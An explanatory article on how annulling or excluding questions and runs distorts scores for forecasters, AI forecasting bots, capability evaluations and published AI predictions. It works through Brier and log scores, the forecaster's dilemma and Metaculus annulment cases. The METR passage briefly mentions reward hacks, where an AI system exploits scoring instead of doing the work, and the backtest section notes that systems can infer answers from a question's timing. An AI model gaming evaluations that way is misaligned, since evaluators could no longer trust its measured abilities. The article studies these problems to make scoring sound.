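# Annulling, excluding and pausing when scoring AI forecasters, capability evaluations and AI-progress predictions

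## What it means to annul, exclude or pause, and how scores are computed

The score of a forecaster, or of an AI system on a test, is usually an average over a list of items, which may be questions about the future or tasks to complete. An exclusion rule is any rule for deciding which items stay on the list. Such decisions arise when tournament organisers cancel questions that turn out to have no answer, when analysts leave out months dominated by a war or a pandemic, when evaluators throw away test runs that crashed, and when people whose predictions failed argue that an unforeseeable event should excuse them.

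In this invented example, two AI forecasting systems, A and B, answer the same ten yes-or-no questions about trade. On eight of them, A gives 80% to the answer that turns out to be right, and B gives 70%. The other two questions ask whether each of two terminals in one port will have handled a million containers by the end of June. A gives each terminal a 90% chance, and B gives each 60%. In May a strike shuts the port, and neither terminal reaches a million in time. The organisers can score both questions as No, drop them, or move the deadline to the end of September, by which time both terminals have passed a million. The table shows each system's average penalty under the Brier score, explained below, where 0 is perfect and lower is better.

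| Treatment of the two port questions | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as No | 0.194 | 0.144 | B |
| Dropped | 0.040 | 0.090 | A |
| Deadline moved, then scored as Yes | 0.034 | 0.104 | A |

The forecasts are the same in every row. B wins only if the port questions are counted, and it is hard to say whether it deserves to. B may have said 60% because it allowed for strikes, or it may just have been cautious, as it was on the other eight questions.

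### Annulling, excluding and pausing

Resolving a question means declaring what happened, so that forecasts on it can receive scores. Annulling a question means cancelling it, so that nobody receives a score. Some platforms write "void" or "N/A" instead, and some keep a separate label for cases where the facts are unclear. Annulment suits a question with no usable answer, such as a conditional question whose condition turns out to be false. For example, Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, lets people forecast tomorrow's rain twice, once assuming that it rains today and once assuming that it does not. One of those assumptions will be false, and Metaculus annuls the question that depends on it.

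Excluding an item means leaving it out of a score even though its answer exists. A question can count for one score and not for another. In a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026, AI forecasting programs ("bots") competed on 297 scored questions, but the platform's professional forecasters answered only a third of them. Metaculus therefore compared the professionals with the bots on 99 questions that both groups were asked and that had no resolution problems. The other 198 still counted in the ranking of the bots against each other.

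Pausing means suspending a question or a scoring period, delaying the resolution, or moving the deadline. A delay alone is fairly harmless. If the port publishes its June figures in August, the scores arrive later but are the same. Moving the deadline changes the event being forecast. A's 90% was a forecast about June, but it is scored in the last row of the table on what happened by September.

Calling an exclusion an annulment makes it sound more innocent. Dropping the two port questions would be an exclusion whatever the organisers called it, because everyone knows that neither terminal reached a million by June.

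### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a way of grading forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to write down something other than what they thought. The score that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed now bears his name. For one yes-or-no question, with p as the stated probability of Yes and o as the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), it is:

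Brier score = (p − o)²

A's forecast of 90% on a port question that ended in No scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. If the terminal had reached its million in time, the same forecast would have scored (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, the usual mark of no skill (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026). Older figures may use Brier's original formula, which adds the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the modern number. His worked example of ten rain forecasts scored 0.19, which would be 0.095 under the modern formula.

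The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Higher is better and 0 is perfect. A gave 90% to Yes and therefore 10% to No, so A scores ln(0.1) = −2.30 on the port question, but would have scored ln(0.9) = −0.11 if the answer had been Yes. The log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example in which raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity, which Metaculus avoids by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

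The choice of scoring rule therefore affects how much a single item can change a forecaster's score. If a forecaster says 99.9% and is wrong, making up the ground lost to someone who guessed 50% takes about three correct forecasts at 90% under the Brier score, and more than ten under the log score. Getting such a question removed therefore helps the forecaster more under the log score.

Both scores are proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. Plausible-looking rules can fail this test. For example, a rule could set the score equal to the probability given to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest forecast is one in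 six, or about 17%, and it scores 0.72 on average. A forecast of 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The Brier score favors the honest forecast, which has an expected penalty of 0.139, compared with 0.153 for the exaggerated one. This guarantee assumes that the question will count whichever face comes up. An exclusion can break that assumption and change which forecast is best.

A relative score compares a forecaster with the others on the same question. The peer score at Metaculus, for example, is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's. The peer scores on a question add up to zero, so annulling the question takes points from forecasters who did better than the rest and erases the negative scores of those who did worse.

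### A record is an average over a chosen set

A forecaster who says 90% should be wrong one time in ten, so a single miss doesn't show whether their forecasts are poorly calibrated. A record is therefore an average, the sum of the scores divided by the number of items. Removing an item takes its score out of the sum and lowers the divisor by one.

Gneiting and Raftery point out that two such averages are directly comparable only if they cover exactly the same set of situations. Otherwise a difference in skill gets mixed up with a difference in difficulty. Their field is weather, where some places and seasons are much easier to predict than others, but the problem is general. It is acute for ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with "superforecasters" (people with exceptional forecasting records), because its first superforecaster sample and its latest AI models have no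 questions in common. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, describes how ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of each question. The adjustment makes a comparison possible but adds an estimate that could be wrong.

The chosen set also includes the days on which forecasts are scored. Forecasters on Metaculus can revise their forecasts while a question is open, and the platform averages their scores over that whole period, as if each day were a separate question. Metaculus explains that the result stays proper only if every day carries the same weight, or at least a weight fixed in advance.

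Forecasters also affect which questions they are scored on, because they can skip some. Coverage is the share of available questions on which a forecaster had a forecast standing, or the share of the time the questions were open during which they had one. In the spring 2026 tournament, a bot called futuresearch answered 51 questions. Its average peer score would have put it in the top five, but it finished 41st because Metaculus ranked bots by the sum of their peer scores, and skipped questions added nothing.

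### What gets scored

AI forecasters are the most direct case, since they state probabilities just as people do. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026, although its human forecasts date from 2024 and the comparison relies on extrapolation. In Metaculus' summer tournament, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

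A few questions can decide margins like these. In the spring tournament, Metaculus scored the professionals an average of 1.25 points per question ahead of the bots over 99 questions, or about 124 points in total. If head-to-head scores follow the peer-score formula, the professionals would gain that much from a single question on which they gave the right answer 90% and the bots gave it 26%. If the tournament had included such a question, annulling it would have erased the lead.

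A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do by having it attempt a set of tasks in one or more runs. The system usually succeeds or fails at each task rather than stating a probability. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from the research organisation METR. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to the AI system's success rate as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system can keep working.

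METR launches six runs for each task, about a thousand runs in total, and has to decide what counts at almost every stage. Its staff restart runs when the infrastructure breaks and repair faulty tasks. They also look for reward hacks, in which the system exploits the scoring instead of doing the work. Several people review suspicious runs before settling their scores. The choice of tasks also affects the result. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time and failed about a third every time. Deleting a handful of the tasks it always failed would have raised its horizon without any change in the model.

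People's predictions about AI progress come in looser forms, from survey answers to whole scenarios. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked the forecasts of 421 survey participants. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk categories in April 2025, and the question resolved as "N/A".

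Published predictions often have no scoring rule until someone grades them. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count for half and 59% if they are excluded. The way predictions are grouped also affects the score. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project checks its own scenario, *AI 2027*, against events. Progress on measurable items ran at roughly 65% of the predicted speed when the graders averaged by category. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. The graders prefer the 65% figure and explain why, but a reader who saw only one figure would not know that there had been a choice.

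### Three facts to establish about any exclusion

Only administrators can resolve or annul a question on Metaculus, so no forecaster can cancel a bad result. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions. It acknowledges that readers should view the partial hits with some suspicion, and it publishes a reason for every verdict. Those reasons make a generous grade easier to spot, but the grader still has a stake in the result.

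**Did they decide before or after the outcome was known?** Someone who writes a rule before a question opens cannot be choosing it to help a particular forecast. After the outcome is known, they can see whom each option helps and may lean towards one without meaning to. In the invented case, the organisers already knew both systems' forecasts and what had happened to the port when they chose between the three rows of the table.

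An exclusion is **outcome-dependent** if its likelihood depends on what happened or on how well the forecaster or system did. For example, Metaculus has a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve Yes on any day before then but No only at the end. If scoring stopped at the landing, the early days would count for more whenever the answer was Yes, and forecasters could improve their scores by starting near 100% and coming down later. Metaculus therefore keeps the days between an early landing and the planned closing date in the average, with a score of zero. For the same reason, it allows a question's closing date to be retroactively moved to an earlier date only if the outcome does not depend on the timing.

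A rule can pass on the first two points and fail on this one. Suppose neutral organisers had announced at the start that a strike would void the port questions, so nobody could accuse them of favouring A. Strikes make a No more likely, so the rule would mostly remove questions that were heading for No, inflating the scores of forecasters who habitually leaned towards Yes. If the port's statistics office had lost its funding instead, the questions would have dropped out whether or not the terminals were on course. Test runs need the same scrutiny. A power cut in the data centre has nothing to do with the AI system's ability, but a run that crashed because the system filled the disk may be a failure that should count towards the score.

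## How an exclusion changes the score and the forecast it rewards

A strike clause like the one at the port does more than flatter people who lean towards Yes. It changes the forecast that a well-informed person should give. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of a strike. With a strike, a terminal has no chance of handling a million containers by the end of June, and without one it has a 75% chance. Call the strike V, because it voids the question, and call a Yes answer Y. The forecaster's probability of a Yes is then:

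P(Y) = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60

If the question counts whatever happens, the best forecast is the honest one, 60%, because the Brier score is proper. If a strike would annul the question, the best forecast is 75%, even though the forecaster's beliefs are the same.

### Deriving the best report

Take any yes-or-no question with a chance p of Yes, and let the forecaster report r. The penalty is (1 − r)² if the answer is Yes and r² if it is No, so the expected Brier score is:

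p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) is the uncertainty of the question, which no report can reduce. The term (r − p)² is the penalty for reporting something other than p, and it is zero only when r equals p.

When every case counts, p is 0.60. A report of 60% has an expected score of 0.24, and a report of 75% has 0.15² + 0.24 = 0.2625. When a strike annuls the question, only the strike-free cases produce a score, and the chance of a Yes in those cases is 0.75. The uncertainty term becomes 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and the report with the lowest expected score is now 75%.

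| Report | Expected score if everything counts | Expected score if a strike annuls |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| 75% | 0.2625 | 0.1875 |

Both scores improve under the annulment rule because the strike-free cases are easier to forecast. The ranking also reverses, so someone who thought carefully about strikes and reported 60% now loses to someone who didn't consider strikes and so reported 75%.

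The same result holds for any proper score, not just the Brier score. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) state in *Dominating countably many forecasts* that if a proper score counts only when some event H occurs, the best report is the forecast conditional on H. The ranking is also the same whether the organisers drop an annulled question or enter it as a zero, because entering zeros multiplies both figures in the right-hand column by 0.8, the chance that there is no strike.

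Bruno de Finetti, who held that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, used the same arrangement, a bet that can be called off, to define conditional probability. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2023) explain in *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* that he treated the statement "A given H" as true if both happen, false if H happens without A, and void if H does not happen. A ticket on the statement pays 1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, and the buyer gets the price back if it is void. In the port case, a ticket bought for 0.75 has a 60% chance of paying 1 and a 20% chance of returning the 0.75, so its expected value is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75, the same as its price. At a price of 0.60, the ticket would be worth 0.72, so anyone who sold it at their honest probability of a Yes would expect to lose 0.12.

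Few real rules are as clean as the strike clause. An ambiguity may lead organisers to annul some of the questions heading for Yes and more of those heading for No. Let s₁ be the chance that a question survives if its answer is Yes, and s₀ the chance that it survives if its answer is No. Then:

Best report = s₁p / (s₁p + s₀(1 − p))

In the port case a Yes always survives, so s₁ is 1. Strikes account for half of the Nos (0.20 out of 0.40), so s₀ is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75 as before. The two survival rates affect the result only through their ratio. A rule can therefore annul nine questions in ten without distorting the forecast, provided it annuls Yeses and Nos at the same rate. Annulling just a few questions can distort it a good deal if they would all have resolved the same way.

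### Exclusions that cost only precision

If s₁ and s₀ are equal, they cancel and the best report is p again. A funding cut at the port's statistics office is an example. If the cut has a 20% chance of happening, annulling the questions when it happens leaves the best report at 60% and the expected score at 0.240. The only drawback is that a forecaster's average becomes less precise. About 80 out of 100 such questions would still be scored, so the margin of error on that average would grow by about 12%.

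Dreev, a user of the prediction-market site Manifold, reaches much the same test in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, arguing that annulment may be the least unfair choice if the ambiguity was no more likely to arise under one answer than under another. The test is good, but it leaves out the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster with no skill says 90% on half the questions and 10% on the other half, and half of each group turn out Yes. Their Brier score is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. If every question on which they leaned the wrong way is then annulled, their score improves to 0.01. This rule passes dreev's test because it removes half of the Yes answers and half of the Nos. It also removes half of the 90% forecasts and half of the 10% forecasts. An exclusion has to be unrelated to the outcome and the forecast taken together, because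 checking each separately can miss even the worst case.

Forecasts can also cause annulments. In dreev's example, someone runs a market on whether they would be happy with a virtual-reality headset, and promises to annul it if they decide not to buy because of the market price. A trader who thinks the chance of happiness is only 10% has little reason to push the price down. If the trader succeeds, the person doesn't buy the headset and everyone gets their money back. If the price recovers and the person buys the headset and is happy with it, the trader loses. The market price therefore tends to stay too high.

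A forecaster who wants a good Brier score can exploit the same feature. For example, a city might plan to build either a bridge or a tunnel, whichever has the higher forecast chance of finishing on time, and annul the question about the other. The forecaster privately gives the bridge 60% and the tunnel 5%. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the city builds the bridge and the expected penalty is 0.24. If the forecaster instead reports 0% for the bridge, the city builds the tunnel, the expected penalty falls to about 0.05, and the false forecast is never scored because the bridge question is annulled. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that ordinary proper scores cannot in general elicit correct forecasts once forecasts affect what happens, even if the forecaster predicts each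 branch separately. One remedy they analyse ties the score to the decision-maker's own payoff. Most of the older theory assumes that forecasts have no such effect. The paper quotes McCarthy, who stated in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

### The forecaster's dilemma

In the port case, the exclusion follows an event related to the outcome, but people often select forecasts by the outcome itself. After a crash or an earthquake, they ask who predicted it and rarely check the forecasts for years in which nothing happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that if forecasters are judged only after catastrophes, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy, and a reckless forecaster can look better than an honest one.

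The argument is short. Start with a proper score S, written as a penalty, and multiply it by a weight w that depends on the outcome. Setting w to 1 for catastrophes and 0 for everything else amounts to keeping only the catastrophes. Let g(y) be the true probability of outcome y. A forecaster who reports the distribution f then has this expected penalty:

Sum over all outcomes y of g(y) × w(y) × S(f, y)

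The product g(y) × w(y) does not depend on the report. Dividing it by its total, C, gives a probability distribution, h(y) = g(y)w(y)/C. The expected penalty is therefore C times what the forecaster would expect under the unweighted score S if outcomes followed h. Because S is proper, the weighted score rewards reporting h, which differs from the true distribution, g, unless the weight is the same for every outcome that can occur.

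Lerch and colleagues credit the result to Gneiting and Ranjan's *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (2011). In that paper, Gneiting and Ranjan criticised an existing test of forecasts because it "can be hedged", meaning that a forecaster can improve their expected result by reporting something they do not believe. For a yes-or-no question, h is the best-report formula above, with the weights in place of the survival rates. If Yes answers have a weight of 1 and No answers a weight of 0, the best report is 100%, however unlikely the event.

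Lerch and colleagues tested how large the effect can be in a simulation where they knew the correct forecast. Each of 10,000 rounds produced a signal and then an outcome scattered around it, with the signal accounting for a third of the variation in outcomes. They compared three forecasts. The "perfect" forecast made the best possible use of the signal. The "unconditional" forecast ignored the signal and always gave the long-run distribution, centred on zero. The "extremist" forecast added 2.5 to the perfect forecast every time, an absurdly large shift given that only about one outcome in 160 is that far above zero. Lower scores are better throughout the table, including for the log score, whose sign Lerch and colleagues reverse.

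| Forecast | Average error, all rounds | Average error, top 5% of outcomes | Log score, all rounds | Log score, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist forecast is by far the worst across all rounds, but it comes first on both measures for the highest 5% of outcomes. This is because an extreme outcome is usually part signal and part luck, and only the signal could be forecast. These top outcomes average about 2.1. In this set-up, the perfect forecast for such an outcome is on average a third of its size, about 0.7, so it falls short by 1.4. The extremist forecast averages 3.2 and overshoots by only 1.1.

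The reversal depends on how much of the outcome is luck. When Lerch and colleagues made the signal strong enough, the perfect forecast scored best even on the extreme cases. The dilemma therefore arises for outcomes that are hard to predict, which include most of what people want forecasts about. Proper weighted scores can emphasise extremes without encouraging exaggeration, and under them the perfect forecast again scores best.

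Lerch and colleagues also used real data, scoring four statistical models' forecasts of US economic growth and inflation for each quarter from early 1985 to mid-2011. They used the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier score over every possible threshold; lower is again better. For inflation in the current quarter, the best model over the whole period let its parameters and its estimate of volatility drift over time, and scored 0.143. The worst model, which had fixed parameters and modelled inflation jointly with three other economic series, scored 0.170. When only the tenth or so of quarters with the highest inflation counted, the joint model came first with 0.203 and the drifting model third with 0.236. On those quarters, all four models also appeared to forecast inflation four quarters ahead better than inflation in the current quarter, which makes no sense as a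 finding about skill.

A tenth of the period is only ten or eleven quarters, so luck could account for some of the reshuffling, and it would be hard to tell without the simulation. Other data show a similar pattern. Lerch and colleagues cite Denrell and Fang's work on the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters, which found that those who did well on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. Denrell and Fang concluded that calling a rare event correctly can be a sign of poor judgment.

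### Leaving out the shocks

Analysts who drop shock periods make the opposite selection, keeping only the quiet months. The mathematics is the same, but the exclusion now favors forecasters who denied that there was any risk.

Suppose forecasters state the chance of a market shock in each of 20 months, and shocks occur in two of those months. One forecaster always says 10%, which matches the actual rate. Another always says 0%. The table also includes a doomsayer who always says 90%.

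| Forecaster | All 20 months | 18 calm months only | 2 shock months only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Always 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Always 90% | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Over all 20 months, the forecaster who said 10% scores (18 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81)/20 = 0.09, which beats the 2/20 = 0.10 of the forecaster who said 0%. Excluding the two shock months gives the 0% forecaster a perfect score. In the formula, this exclusion sets s₁ to zero, which makes 0% the best report whatever the true risk. Scoring only the shock months would instead favor whoever forecast the highest risk.

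The shock months are evidence for the 10% forecaster's claim that shocks happen about one month in ten. An analyst might leave them out in good faith because nobody could have foreseen them, but the forecaster's claim was about how often shocks happen, not when. Dropping those months also removes the only ones in which the 0% forecaster could have scored worse than the 10% forecaster.

Scoring the full record doesn't reliably identify the better forecaster either. The lead of 0.01 is small and rests on two events. With only one shock, the two forecasters would have tied at 0.05, and with none, the 0% forecaster would have won. If the true risk is 10% a month and the months are independent, two or more shocks occur in 20 months about 61% of the time, so the better forecaster has about a 61% chance of coming out ahead when every month is counted. A longer record would improve those odds. If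 the shocks are excluded, the chance is zero however long the record is.

The log score separates the two forecasters more sharply. Over all 20 months, the 10% forecaster averages −0.33. The 0% forecaster averages minus infinity, or −0.69 if its forecasts are raised to Metaculus' minimum of 0.1%. Excluding the shock months puts the 0% forecaster ahead again.

This example is the extreme case because the excluded event is what the forecasters were predicting. If the questions had been about container traffic or election results, a shock would have made some answers more likely without settling them. Dropping the shock months would then have shifted the best report only part of the way, as the strike clause does.

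### Selecting by forecast, or by facts known beforehand

It is often reasonable to look at only part of a record. A shop may want to know whether its forecasts are good for bestsellers, and a bank may care mainly about turbulent months. Whether this is reasonable depends on how one picks the cases.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, considers a supermarket with a daily sales forecast for each of some 10,000 items. The forecasts are correct in the sense that items forecast to sell five a day really do average five. If an item sells 1,234 units one day, a good forecast for it will typically have been lower, though most people assume it would have been 1,234 on average. This is because days with unusually high sales are mostly days on which luck raised the item's sales. Items that sold nothing all look over-forecast, because sales cannot be negative and every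 forecast was therefore above zero. When the items are sorted by what they sold, the forecasts look too low for the bestsellers and too high for the slow sellers, even though they are correct.

Tichy's remedy is to group items by their forecast and check whether those forecast to sell about five a day sold five on average, then do the same for those forecast to sell 50. A calibrated forecaster passes this test at every level, because calibration means that items with a given forecast sell that amount on average. Lerch and colleagues give the same advice for the same reason.

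Selecting on facts that the forecasters already knew is also safe. Suppose the bank keeps only months that began with market volatility above some level, and every forecaster could see the volatility. Their probabilities for those months already take it into account. Keeping or dropping such a month multiplies the expected penalty of every possible report by the same number, so the report that was best before is still best. Both the shocks and the false alarms in the selected months are still scored. Selecting on a fact that was settled before the forecasts were due, but hidden from the forecasters, is not safe. If union members had secretly voted to strike before that date, dropping the ports concerned would distort the scores just as dropping them after the strike would.

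Selecting questions by forecast is safer than selecting them by outcome, but the selection should not use forecasts that a forecaster can adjust to avoid being scored. If only forecasts of 90% or more count, someone who believes the probability is 92% on half their questions and 99% on the other half can exclude the first half by reporting 89% on them. Their expected score on the remaining questions then falls from about 0.042 to 0.010.

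Choosing cases by one forecaster's numbers and then checking another's calibration on them can also mislead. Suppose one forecaster says 60% on 100 questions, while a better-informed rival says 90% on half of them and 30% on the rest, and both are calibrated. On the questions where the rival said 90%, the answer will be Yes about 90% of the time, so the forecaster who said 60% will look badly calibrated. The rival is better, by an expected 0.09 in Brier score on either half, but the 60% forecasts were honest and calibrated over the full 100 questions.

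Tests of AI forecasters can involve a less obvious form of outcome selection. Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so researchers often "backtest" a system by giving it only information from before some past date and asking it about events since then. The questions must have known answers, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this requirement can reveal the answer. For example, a question written in 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 could be used in a 2025 backtest because the answer was already known to be No. A Yes could not have been known until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A system that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can therefore work out the answer without knowing anything about her health.

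The direction is reversed for a question such as whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, because a Yes can arrive early but a No has to wait until 2036. Among questions of this kind that have already resolved, s₀ is zero, and the formula gives 100% as the best report. Paleka and colleagues found that early resolution gave away the answer to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and that at least 10% of another was trivial to forecast for a similar reason. Those shares are large enough to affect a close comparison, though not to turn a poor forecaster into a good one. They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Questions are then selected by closing date instead of by outcome, and anyone could have made that selection in advance.

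### Announcing a rule beforehand or choosing it afterwards

If the organisers announce the strike clause before the question opens, they in effect change the question from "Will the terminal reach a million by June?" to "If there is no strike, will the terminal reach a million by June?" The right answer to the new question is 75%, and the Brier score is still proper for it. The change is honest, and the new question may well be the one the organisers want answered.

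Metaculus' paired conditional questions work the same way as the two about tomorrow's rain. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of two questions on whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below a market value of $1 trillion. Forecasters put the chance at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing had more than 5% of the market by March 2024, and at 44% if it did not. Calculating the overall chance that Alphabet would fall below $1 trillion also requires the chance that Bing passes 5%.

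Readers can miss this because the strike clause is usually in the small print beneath a question that sounds unconditional. A newspaper that reports "forecasters give the terminal a 75% chance" overstates the chance by 15 points, even though every forecaster answered the question correctly.

Forecasters also have hardly any reason to answer a conditional question accurately when its condition is unlikely to be met. If a question has a 1% chance of being scored, a forecast that is 30 percentage points off adds an expected penalty of 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009 to the forecaster's total, compared with 0.09 on an ordinary question. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How I learned to stop trusting prediction markets* makes the corresponding point about markets, arguing that skilled traders stay away when annulment is likely, so nobody should cite the price.

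The effect is different if the organisers choose the rule after the strike. They asked about June with strikes included, and careful forecasters said 60%, but they then grade those forecasts as if the question had been about a June without strikes. Nobody can revise a forecast to suit the new rule, so the credit goes to people whose answers were right for a different question. If the strike had not happened, no one would have proposed an exclusion, and a forecaster who had allowed for a strike would have taken the full penalty for caution.

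A person with a stake in the result can use annulment to get a free bet. In an extreme case that dreev describes, someone opens a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and puts all their money on Yes. If aliens arrive, the bettor wins. If not, the bettor disputes whether the question meant extraterrestrial aliens and suggests that refunding everyone would be fairest. The refund helps only the traders who were about to lose, though it looks neutral because it treats all traders alike.

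Habitual leniency also affects forecasts on questions that the organisers never annul. Suppose forecasters have seen organisers excuse strikes before and think there is an even chance they will do so again. Half of the strike cases would then still be scored, so the question counts with a probability of 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the best report is 0.60/0.90, or about 67%. That figure is wrong both for the question with strikes counted and for the question with strikes excluded. Another forecaster with the same view of the port, who expects the organisers to be stricter, would report a figure closer to 60%. The gap between their scores would then measure how well each had predicted the organisers' behaviour.

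## Writing and applying annulment rules in forecasting tournaments

Sometimes forecasters openly predict what the organisers will do. In May 2022, Metaculus (2022) opened a question on whether another of its questions, about Russian troops in Kyiv, would resolve ambiguously. The 28 participants put the chance at 50%, and the Kyiv question did resolve ambiguously.

The original question, Metaculus' *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?*, had 760 forecasters and looked simple. A Yes required at least 100 troops to enter. Metaculus explains that some Russian soldiers clearly did, and probably more than 100, but nobody had conclusive evidence of the number. Organisers cannot prevent every case like this, but they can make their response predictable, so that forecasters spend their effort on the war rather than on guessing what the staff will decide.

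### Unclear facts and defective questions

Metaculus has two labels for questions that it cannot resolve. Staff use "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's wording does not settle how to resolve it. Metaculus scores neither, so the choice of label does not affect anyone's total, but organisers can use it to see whether a question needed better evidence or better wording.

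Metaculus added the second label only in April 2023. In March 2022, stanulamstan and AlyssaStevens (2022) asked when Kyiv would fall if it fell that year. The city clearly did not fall, but Metaculus had no other label and recorded the question as Ambiguous. Counting ambiguous resolutions from before April 2023 therefore overstates how often the facts were in doubt.

The Kyiv troops question failed because there was no clear consensus about what had happened. A question can also fail because its source is missing. Metaculus' *What will the average cost of a ransomware kit be in 2022?* (2022), which 49 people forecast, relied on a figure from a Microsoft report. Microsoft left the figure out that year, and Metaculus staff could not find a substitute.

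Other questions fail because they are underspecified. One was about the Google Trends index of the newsletter platform Substack at the end of 2022, but Google calculates that index relative to the date range the user selects, so there was no single answer. Another was about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", which researchers define in several ways, depending on which energy inputs and outputs they count. A third was about whether Russia would order a general mobilization. Its criteria departed from the usual meaning of the term and did not allow for the partial mobilization that Russia ordered.

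Authors also make assumptions that turn out to be false. One Metaculus question asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature before 2026 to explain its news feed recommendations. The author did not know that Facebook already had one. A harder case is Metaculus' *Will a technical problem be identified as the cause of the crash* (2022), which assumed that investigators would publish a cause for the March 2022 crash of China Eastern Airlines flight 5735. The 70 forecasters gave a technical problem a 15% chance, and Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous that November. According to Bloomberg's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Deliberate Fuel Cutoff* (2026), China had still not released a final report four years after the crash, although US investigators had found that someone deliberately cut off the fuel to the engines. The author could have avoided the problem by stating that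 official silence until a set date would count as No.

### When only one answer can be proved

The fourth reason on Metaculus' list, imbalanced outcomes, affects forecasts even if nobody disputes the question. One question asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A single credible news report would have proved a Yes, but the staff could have proved a No only by checking every prediction market for hacks, scams and wrong resolutions. Another question asked whether anyone would manage to withdraw assets from the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX before 2023, and the staff had no access to the withdrawal records needed to rule that out.

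Suppose the organisers score such a question if the event happens and annul it if they cannot prove that it did not. If they can never prove a No, only a Yes is ever scored, and the best-report formula gives 100% whatever the forecaster believes. Even if they can prove one No in ten, someone who believes the chance is 5% should report 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 34%.

Metaculus therefore annuls such a question even when the event clearly happens. If it resolved the question as Yes, experienced users would learn to raise their forecasts on every similar question. Annulment does discard a known answer, and it seems unfair to the forecasters who predicted the event. The policy works only if staff apply it consistently, which is hardest when the event has just made headlines.

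Two old Metaculus questions with the same wording show what can happen otherwise. *Will FTX default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets* (2021) stood at 2% when FTX collapsed in November 2022. It resolved Yes, and the community forecast scored −272 on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and certainty about the right answer earns 100. *Will Binance default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets*, about a rival exchange, ended at 5% and resolved as Ambiguous. If it had resolved No, a steady forecast of 5% would have earned about 93 points. People who gave low forecasts on both questions therefore lost points on FTX and gained none on Binance. If the Binance question resolved as Ambiguous because nobody could show that Binance had honoured every request, the FTX question had the same defect from the day it opened, and Metaculus should have annulled it too under the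 present policy.

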